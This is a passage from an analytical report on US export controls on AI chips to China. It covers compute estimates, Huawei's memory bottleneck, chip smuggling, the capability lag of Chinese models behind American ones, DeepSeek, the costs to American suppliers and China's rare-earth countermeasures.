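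More restrictions may follow. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said the government will tighten controls if it confirms that the most advanced chips reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, expects both parties to support legislation in the next Congress. Senators of both parties asked about smuggling at Huang's hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But Trump said both views in the dispute among his officials were acceptable, which does not suggest a settled policy.

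Rhodium Group has estimated how each direction would change the gap in compute. In one scenario, the United States makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent chips through the large American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces the controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the ratio of American compute to all the compute available to Chinese firms in 2030.

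| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals and licensed renting | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls leave a wider gap in both columns, whether Chinese growth is slow or fast. But advocates of selling believe that the policy itself affects that growth, because denial pushes China to build its own industry and sales discourage it. If they are entirely right, deals would lead to slow Chinese growth and strict controls to fast Chinese growth, and the ratio would be 5 to 1 either way. So even on the assumptions of the dependence argument, selling does no better than strict controls in 2030. To be the better policy, selling would need some further benefit, such as the revenue or the ability to cut off rented compute in a crisis, which is much easier than recovering chips already sold.

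Strict controls do better before 2030. Rhodium expects the gap to widen to 12 to 1 in 2027 under strict controls, compared with a peak of 7 to 1 under deals. If national totals are a fair guide to what the leading developers can use, and algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, a 7 to 1 ratio keeps China about ten months behind and a 12 to 1 ratio about thirteen. If efficiency only triples each year, the difference between the two policies grows from about three months to about six.

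## Measuring what the controls achieve

Rhodium's forecasts describe how much compute China will have, which matters only if less compute makes its AI weaker. An analyst can check the controls by adding up the compute Chinese developers have and then testing their models against American ones. Connecting the two results is the hardest part, because Chinese and American companies differ in much more than their supply of chips.

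### China's compute, line by line

Chinese companies can import chips legally, buy chips made in China, buy smuggled ones, or rent chips in other countries. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, which bases them on company accounts, customs records, court documents and satellite images.

According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million. Legal imports and domestic production supplied the other 1.3 million or so, including about 220,000 from legal imports of the H20.

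Huawei chips probably accounted for another 700,000 H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Most of the 2025 chips were the 910C, which is about 0.8 times as fast as an H100, and most of the others were an older model about a third as fast as an H100. The remaining 400,000 or so H100-equivalents would be chips from smaller Chinese designers and other legal imports, such as the H800.

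Epoch AI expects Huawei to make another 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Smaller designers would add about 220,000 if Huawei keeps its 80 per cent share of Chinese production. Nvidia's licensed sales added perhaps 80,000 in its third quarter before the company stopped shipping.

| Source of compute (H100-equivalents) | By the end of 2025 | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports of the H20 and H200 | 220,000 | about 80,000 |
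| Huawei | about 700,000 | 880,000 |
| Smaller Chinese designers and other legal imports | about 400,000 | about 220,000 |
| Smuggling | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | no estimate |
| Total inside China | about 2 million | about 1.2 million, plus smuggling |
| Chips rented abroad | no estimate | no estimate |

Remote access is the least known of these. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so a cluster in Malaysia that a Chinese developer rents does not count as Chinese. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company, gives some idea of the scale. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If those 86,000 were the same mix of models that Epoch AI assumes for the missing 50,000, they came to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a tenth of the total inside China. Some of Megaspeed's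 customers may not have been Chinese, but other companies also rented chips to Chinese developers.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The smuggling report implies a similar share for China. It puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a total of 22 million, and China's 2 million would be 9 per cent of that. Both estimates of China's share may be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that data on Chinese computing clusters include only verified systems and are therefore lower bounds.

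China's share is probably falling. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about as many as the whole world had at the end of 2025. By the table's figures, China would finish 2026 with about 7 per cent of the world's stock, or 8 per cent if smugglers matched their 2025 volume. Those percentages exclude Google's own chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of these chips in the third quarter, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

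### Why memory limits Huawei

Epoch AI's central estimates imply that the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 3.8 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Huawei would make 1.5 million chips averaging 0.59 H100-equivalents each, for a total of 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips averaging 3.9 each, for a total of 23 million. Nvidia would thus make about four times as many chips, and they would be nearly seven times as fast on average. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, Huawei's total would be at most 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

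This compares two companies, and Nvidia sells worldwide, so it is not the ratio between China and the United States. It also uses peak speeds, and developers probably get a smaller share of the peak from Huawei's chips because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

Huawei's immediate problem is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI divides the 1.5 million chips by where their memory comes from:

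- 750,000 use slower memory of a kind common in phones. These chips are best at reading a user's request, which needs less memory speed than writing the answer.
- 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or that smugglers brought in during 2025.
- 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory.

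Fewer than one chip in six therefore has Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The stockpile held about 13 million stacks at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects it to run out this year.

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase the silicon wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would produce only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. That would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output, which could be close to 100 million by then.

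Huawei's processors will fall further behind Nvidia's while its memory supply catches up. Counting only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory for Huawei, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it produces about 200 times as much compute. In 2028 it would have 11 times as much memory and get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it would still produce about 100 times as much. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy EUV machines, and Epoch AI expects it to fit only about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC until at least 2030.

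Smuggling more high-bandwidth memory would help Huawei, but not enough for it to catch up with Nvidia. If smugglers brought in ten times as much in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to Huawei that year, at a cost of over $40 billion, Huawei's output would rise to about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. By 2030 domestic supply could help Huawei as much as that smuggling would. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to this memory as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is six to nine times China's entire stock at the end of 2025, but at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

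Huawei also plans to stack two layers of processor circuits, which would let it fit more transistors in a chip without better lithography. Its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

The gap is narrower for running models, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic. Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's when measured by the total memory speed of the chips each company ships, compared with 1 per cent when measured by arithmetic. The controls therefore restrict China's ability to train models more than its ability to run them.

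### How much smugglers bring in

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with the chips that leave lawful sellers. Prosecutors and journalists had alleged the diversion of about 280,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases make up nine-tenths of that, one against employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other over Megaspeed's missing chips. The courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and Megaspeed says it complies with US export law.

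Some of those chips may never have reached China, and other smuggling has gone unnoticed. If half the alleged chips arrived, and those 140,000 were a quarter of all chips smuggled, the total would be 560,000. Epoch AI ran a simulation that drew each uncertain number thousands of times from a range of plausible values, and got a median of 530,000.

The detection rate matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI chose a median of 25 per cent partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. In the simple calculation, the estimate falls from 1.4 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent to 175,000 at 80 per cent.

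Epoch AI's other estimate starts with the sellers inside China. Reporters had found dozens of dealers and learned how many chips some of them sold. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by their likely sales and added an allowance for buyers who did not use a dealer. The result was a median of 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful seller and reach a buyer, so the two methods should give about the same total. Epoch AI averaged the simulated results, giving more weight to the estimate based on court cases. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, this median is closer to the higher estimate because both sets of results include some very large totals that raise the averages.

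The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but they are not fully independent, because a few cases appear in both. If both methods share an error, such as missing smugglers who evade both journalists and the police, averaging them also makes the range narrower than either method alone would justify.

Other evidence supports the scale, if not the exact figure. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000 for that year. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, traced only 50 shipments worth $13.4 million, but considers this almost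 certainly an understatement. Nearly all of the total is therefore inferred from a few large cases and trade patterns.

Smuggling seems to have grown from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Part of the increase came from a switch to faster chips, since the number of chips rose by only two-thirds.

### Whether China has enough chips in one place

Satellite images can help reveal whether a country has one very large cluster, which a national total doesn't show. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that cost about $6.4 billion and holds an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts used signs such as moving fans on the cooling towers to judge which buildings were running, and estimated their power from the cooling equipment.

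Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the capacity of a larger site in Horinger's region at 123,000 H100-equivalents, possibly for ByteDance, and projects 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027.

Assuming, as before, that a developer gets 40 per cent of peak speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 36 days at Horinger. That is more operations than Epoch AI roughly estimates were used to train GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A run five times as large, which is Epoch AI's rough estimate for xAI's Grok 4, would take six months at Horinger and less than two weeks at Colossus 2. China therefore has enough chips in one place to repeat large American training runs of 2025, but not enough to keep up with a developer using a site like Colossus 2.

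It is less clear that developers can get 40 per cent of peak speed from Huawei's chips in a long training run. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones on its Capabilities Index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Late in 2025, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored about 145 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the nine-point gap is seven to eight months of progress.

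The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. It treats models like students and tasks like exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task from the pattern of successes and failures. The probability that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. In April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

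DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. The difference comes mainly from the choice of tests. On three mathematics competitions, both V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored at least 96 per cent, so those tests could no longer distinguish the models. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 78 per cent. Developers cannot train on private questions, even by accident. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, but it chose its tests before seeing the scores and reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check that it was running the model properly.

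The lag was shorter by summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of about six months. In hacking, it was four months behind, matching an American model from February. The newer Kimi K3 did better but remained well behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit known flaws, while the best American models did so in about 20.

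Several widely reported figures make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 per cent for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. The percentage gap between models' scores shrinks as they approach the top of a test, whatever happens to the lag. If one model scores 98 per cent and another 96, they are only two points apart, but the weaker one makes twice as many mistakes.

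The most recent evidence suggests that the gap between American and Chinese models has widened. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that on 8 December, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, compared with a gap of 4 points in January. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models lag by up to nine months.

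Part of the gap's growth from 4 points to 18 may come from changes to the ranking. Its newest version gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, and Chinese models do relatively badly on both. But a change in the test does not explain why the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in a little over a month, when the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

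A lag in months also depends on how the analyst treats the time between releases. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three options. The analyst can compare a model with the American model scoring just below it, with the one scoring just above it, or with a smooth line through all the American models. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 139 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 137 in September 2024, and its o1 had scored 143 in December. R1 was therefore four months behind by the first method and one month behind by the second. Fitting a line, as CAISI does, avoids most of this problem, and scaling01 prefers it.

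| Measure | Period | Gap between Chinese and American models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | From 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months, or 4 in hacking |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6 per cent |
| Artificial Analysis | December 2026 | 18 points, up from 4 in January |

A lag of six to nine months fits these results for late 2026, and the December ranking suggests the upper half of that range. All the methods compare released models, so they miss any difference in how long each side waits before releasing its best models.

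### The argument over DeepSeek

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, and R1, which followed in January, became the best-known test of the controls. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It later said that the additional training that turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, cost about $294,000.

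The reported hours are believable. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which would require each H800 to run at about a third of its peak speed, a normal rate. But the $5.6 million covered only the final run. DeepSeek's report excluded earlier research and experiments from that figure, and renting 2,048 chips for two months costs much less than buying them.

Critics concluded that the controls had failed, or even that scarcity had made Chinese engineers more inventive. DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as xAI's Grok 3, an American model that took nearly 90 times as many. These totals leave out the compute that R1 uses while it reasons, but the difference is too large to be measurement error, and xAI's training was evidently far less efficient than DeepSeek's.

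Supporters replied that DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that Nvidia designed to get around the first version of the rules, so its success showed a flaw in the thresholds rather than in the policy. Dario Amodei also argued that V3 was roughly in line with the falling cost of training. On Epoch AI's figures, he was only partly right. V3 used about an eighth of the compute of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months earlier. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, six months would explain only a threefold saving. However, the figure for Claude is speculative, and some estimates of algorithmic progress are high enough to explain the whole saving.

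DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Later events support this. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its next reasoning model, R2, on Huawei's chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. By April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, whereas R1 had been at most about four months behind on Epoch AI's index.

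DeepSeek has found Huawei's chips more useful for running models than for training them. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips to run models and has no current plans to train on them. These chips would amount to about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and to half the number that Epoch AI estimates will be produced this year. Other Chinese companies may be further along with training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses the delivery company Meituan's report that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips.

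DeepSeek's V3 and R1 showed that a skilled team could come close to the frontier with a small fraction of the usual compute, but not that it could stay there. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI now has more than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's models no longer lead even among Chinese models.

### How much of the lag the controls caused

The effect of the controls is the difference between China's actual lag and the lag it would have had without them, which nobody can observe. A rough estimate has to start with how many chips China would have bought. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Suppose that without controls China would have had 20 per cent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 instead of 10, and the United States 62 per cent instead of 72. The American advantage in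 new compute would then have been about 3 to 1 instead of 7 to 1.

If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, the 7 to 1 compute ratio corresponds to a lag of about ten months and the 3 to 1 ratio to a lag of about six. The controls would then account for the difference of roughly four months. On the same assumptions, smuggling saved Chinese developers about two months by adding 50% to the compute China got legally or made itself.

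If efficiency improves only threefold a year, the calculation gives a lag of 22 months with the controls and 12 without. The actual lag is much shorter than 22 months, so either algorithms improve faster than threefold a year or something else is helping Chinese developers keep up.

One candidate is distillation from American models. It hides part of the controls' effect, since the lag would be longer without it. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation alongside export controls among the pressures on Chinese laboratories, so the wider gap this autumn may be due as much to account closures as to a shortage of chips.

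A developer's skill can also hide the effect of the controls. When Z.ai's relatively small GLM-5.3 appeared to match leading public American models in August, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offered the company's great skill as the simplest explanation. An analyst who looked only at test scores would see a small lag and might conclude that chips hardly matter, when an unusually good team was making up for the shortage of chips.

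Chinese firms' lower revenue has the opposite effect. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American competitors even without the controls. The extra 10 per cent of the world's stock in the example is about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, which would have cost around $40 billion at the prices in the Supermicro case. China's largest technology companies could have paid that over several years, but they might not have. The AI firms' low revenue may also be partly a result of the controls, because a company short of chips cannot serve as many customers.

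Electricity helps China compensate for weaker chips. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.25 for a cluster of real H100s. A country with plenty of power can accept the extra consumption, though an American company waiting for a grid connection might not. Plentiful power therefore reduces the harm the controls do to China, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

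Europe is a useful comparison because its developers can buy any chip they can afford. In May 2025 the French company Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, released Medium 3, which scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's Qwen3 had scored 139 a week or so earlier, and DeepSeek's R1 had scored the same in January. Unrestricted access to chips was not enough to put Mistral at the frontier, and both Chinese companies did better under the controls. Chips therefore probably do not explain the whole American lead. They may still be important to China, whose companies have the engineers and the home market to use more of them.

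Epoch AI's series on the lag is little help in measuring the controls' effect because it begins in 2023, after the first controls, and has no earlier period for comparison. The controls tightened in stages, so if compute matters as much as the scaling laws suggest, their effect should be stronger now than ever. The wider gap in December fits that, but it reflects only one autumn, when American companies were also releasing new models unusually fast.

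The chips China missed in the past few years may also matter less than those it could still buy. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Those exports would have more than doubled the compute China had at the end of 2025. Assuming tenfold progress, multiplying China's compute by 2.5 would shorten its lag by nearly five months, which is more than the controls have gained so far when calculated the same way.

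The coming year should provide a better test, because Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running out and the grace period for rented chips ends in February. But American companies are restricting access to their models over the same months, so a longer lag alone would not show which measure caused it. Analysts could separate the effects by comparing Chinese developers that relied on rented American chips with those that already used Huawei's. The chip shortage is the more likely cause if only the first group falls behind, while the loss of American models' answers becomes a better explanation if both fall behind equally.

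## Counting the costs and the countermoves

The controls have added perhaps four months of delay, which is worth having only if they don't do too much harm. American suppliers lose sales, and the controls also hurt Chinese civilians and third countries. China has added to the harm by withholding minerals that American factories need.

### What a ban on a general input withholds

A ban on selling AI chips to a rival country affects its hospitals, schools and shops as well as its military, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Civilians lose almost nothing when the ban covers only missile parts.

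If AI adds as little to growth as Acemoglu expects, a four-month delay costs China roughly $4 billion a year for as long as the lag lasts. With the updated inputs, it costs roughly $40 billion a year. That is $3 to $30 a year per person. These figures don't include the patients whom a better medical tool would have saved.

Most everyday uses need few chips, though, and China has more than enough for them, so a Chinese teacher can still use a chatbot. The controls hurt uses that need a lot of compute, such as AI agents and drug design. These may be among the most valuable civilian uses, and their benefits would reach other countries too, since a drug discovered in Shanghai would also treat patients in Ohio.

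Exempting medicine or education would not help much, because such exemptions would be as hard to police as the November rule's exemption for recommender systems. The loss therefore counts against the policy, whatever its strategic aim, for anyone who cares about the welfare of Chinese people for its own sake.

Generality also makes denial costly at home, because users of a general-purpose technology help pay for its improvement. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, an AI developer and one industry each had a net gain of 10. If the developer can also sell to a foreign industry a quarter of the size, it has more reason to improve its model, and the home industry's gain rises to about 12.2. Barring the foreign buyer would then cost the home industry 18 per cent of its gain, even though it can still buy the model. This holds only if the developer is limited by a lack of customers, which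 AI chip companies today are not.

### American suppliers

The best evidence on suppliers comes from a New York Fed study, *Securing Technological Leadership*. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) measured what happened to American companies after the Commerce Department restricted their Chinese customers. They identified Chinese organisations added to three government lists, including the Entity List, and used a database of business relationships to find each one's American suppliers. They then compared these suppliers with similar-sized firms in the same industry that also sold to China but had no listed customer.

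The share-price analysis covers 250 cases involving 156 suppliers from 2010 to 2022. It measures how far a supplier's shares moved, beyond what general market movements would predict, from 10 days before the announcement to 20 days after. The analysis of the other outcomes compares the three years before a listing with the three years after.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change after a customer's listing |
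|---|---|
| Share price | Down 2.5%, or $857 million for the average supplier |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average |
| Capital spending | No clear change |
| Endings of business with unlisted Chinese customers | Up 50–75% |
| New Chinese customers | Down 60–68% |

The suppliers gave up more business than the law required, probably for fear that an unlisted customer would pass their goods to a listed one. Crosignani and colleagues found that the suppliers did not make up for the lost business over three years by gaining customers in the United States or in friendly countries. Banks also lent the suppliers less and charged them more.

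The study's best-known figure, a total loss of $130 billion in market value, is the average loss multiplied by 156 suppliers. The 95 per cent range for the fall in share prices over the period ending two days after the announcement is 1.5 to 3.8 per cent, so the total could be anywhere from about $80 billion to $200 billion. The estimates for revenue and jobs may be a little high, because the main sample leaves out 17 cases in which a later listing of the customer hurt the supplier's shares more than the first did.

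A larger problem is that the study covers bans on named customers, and its share-price data end in 2022, so it is weak evidence about the country-wide controls on AI chips. Nvidia fared very differently under those controls. Its revenue rose from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $130 billion two years later, while the controls on its best products tightened. Buyers elsewhere wanted more AI chips than Nvidia could make, so it could usually sell them the chips it could not sell in China. The exception was the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China. It had to write off most of its H20 stock when the government blocked sales.

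The cost to Nvidia should therefore stay small while chips are scarce. If demand falls, Nvidia could fail to replace its lost market, as the companies in the New York Fed study did.

Estimates of the cost depend on how far the controls go. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) calculates that American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year if all semiconductor trade with China stopped at once. About $62 billion of that would go to firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan, and only $9 billion to firms in mainland China. This ban is much wider than the present one, and the model also assumes that Washington does not use its power over foreign goods made with American technology, although it does. The result is still a good argument for acting with allies, since otherwise their firms would gain most of the sales that American firms lose.

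*Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a Federal Reserve working paper, models trade in technology between rivals and finds that a government that cares only about consumption has no reason to restrict exports. Restrictions can be justified if the government also values national security. Supporters defend the controls on roughly these grounds, so the policy's worth depends on how much four months adds to national security.

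### Whether the controls sped up China's chip industry

Jensen Huang and other critics argue that tighter controls hasten China's self-reliance. China was already doing a great deal to become self-reliant before October 2022, and a fair test of the argument has to start there. *Made in China 2025*, a government plan from 2015, aimed for Chinese companies to supply 70 per cent of the country's core components and basic materials within ten years. Portulans Institute's *China's Critical Technology Surge* (2025) estimates that China has invested over $150 billion in chips since 2015, and judges that the investment succeeded mainly in less valuable work such as assembly and packaging.

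China's state funding for chips was already growing before the controls and kept growing after them. Its main chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2024 round was about 15 per cent larger than the 300 billion it would have raised had it grown by the same proportion as the second. Two earlier rounds are too few to establish a trend, but the figures do not suggest that Beijing began to take chips seriously only in 2022.

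The years before 2022 are an imperfect baseline, however, because the United States had already restricted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. Those measures may have influenced the second round of funding, and they gave both companies a reason to find new suppliers. CSIS reports that Huawei plans to remove American components from its whole supply chain, including chip-design software. When Huawei replaced Google's Android on its phones, it could build on open-source software, but it would have to develop chip-design software almost from scratch.

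The New York Fed study provides the best evidence of cause and effect. Chinese firms that Washington listed formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, and ended more with American ones, than other Chinese firms did. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, so they seem to have replaced the Americans one for one. Revenue rose at companies outside the United States that already sold to the listed firms. The controls therefore pushed Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers, but the number of suppliers does not measure how good the new ones were.

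For AI chips, the limits on what Huawei can make have so far mattered more than the customers it gains from the ban on Nvidia's best products. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* names the equipment controls as the first bottleneck, because they raise the cost of making chips in the quantities frontier models need.

China can, however, make older kinds of chip without the most advanced machines. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), from a commission that advises the US Congress, warns that Chinese factories could flood the market with these chips and leave the United States dependent on China for the chips in ordinary electronics. The controls may have added to this risk by leaving Chinese chipmakers with plenty of money and few advanced machines to spend it on.

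China has also refused chips that Washington was willing to sell. In the summer of 2025, weeks after the United States again allowed sales of the H20 to China, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Sales of the H200 were better but still weak. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" and attributed it to the growth of China's own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Regulators in Beijing are also considering whether to stop Chinese companies from having advanced chips made abroad.

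These refusals suggest that selling more chips would not end China's drive for self-reliance, which weakens the case for selling. But they are also awkward for supporters of the controls, because China's distrust of American supply must come partly from the three times Washington cut it off. If so, the controls have had an effect that lifting them would not reverse.

### Minerals

China can also withhold supplies. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in products such as strong magnets and lasers. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) says that China also supplies more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's hold on critical minerals to policies that began under Deng Xiaoping, long before anyone thought of controlling AI chips.

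On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in radar, fibre-optic cable and ammunition. Luck and Gray found in *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* that China had often answered American measures with mineral controls within days.

The next round had more to do with tariffs. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring licences for seven rare earths. They included dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures in electric cars and missiles. In October it added five more and claimed authority over foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths, much as Washington claims authority over foreign chips made with American tools. *China's rare earth controls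 can 'forbid any country on Earth from participating'* (Ma, 2025) reports a former White House adviser's warning that the rules could shut any country out of the modern economy.

China's October controls came ten days after the United States extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those already on it. After the two presidents met at the end of that month, the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and China suspended the October controls.

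That was the second American retreat of the year. In the early summer, carmakers had halted some production because they could not get enough magnets. In July the United States lifted its new restrictions on chip-design software and promised licences for the H20, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the chip's return as part of the deal over magnets. Tariffs started much of the 2025 dispute, so the chip controls did not cause all of it. But China did use its minerals to get chip controls relaxed, and this is the most damaging countermove so far.

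Rhodium Group thinks concern about retaliation will help keep the United States from committing fully to either strict controls or open sales. Events of the last month are some evidence against that. Washington issued the rule on rented chips on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China did not respond with a new mineral control. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its gallium ban, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports.

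However, China's extensions last only two months, compared with a year for the first suspensions, so Beijing can soon bring the controls back without announcing anything new. The table shows the position in early December.

| Chinese control | Main goods | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales to the United States (December 2024) | Gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
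| Ban on sales to US military users (December 2024) | All goods with both civilian and military uses | In force |
| Licences (April 2025) | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| Wider licences (October 2025) | Five more rare earths, battery materials, industrial diamonds, foreign products with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The two measures still in force affect American arms makers most. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), from Chinese state media, confirms that the ban on exports to military users has never lapsed. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that exporters still need a licence for each sale of the seven rare earths. Shipments had not fully recovered by the September summit in Washington, when the White House was still working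 to return them to "appropriate levels".

Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a friendly hour-long meeting that did not resolve the disputes over chips and export controls. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the rare-earth suspension ends.

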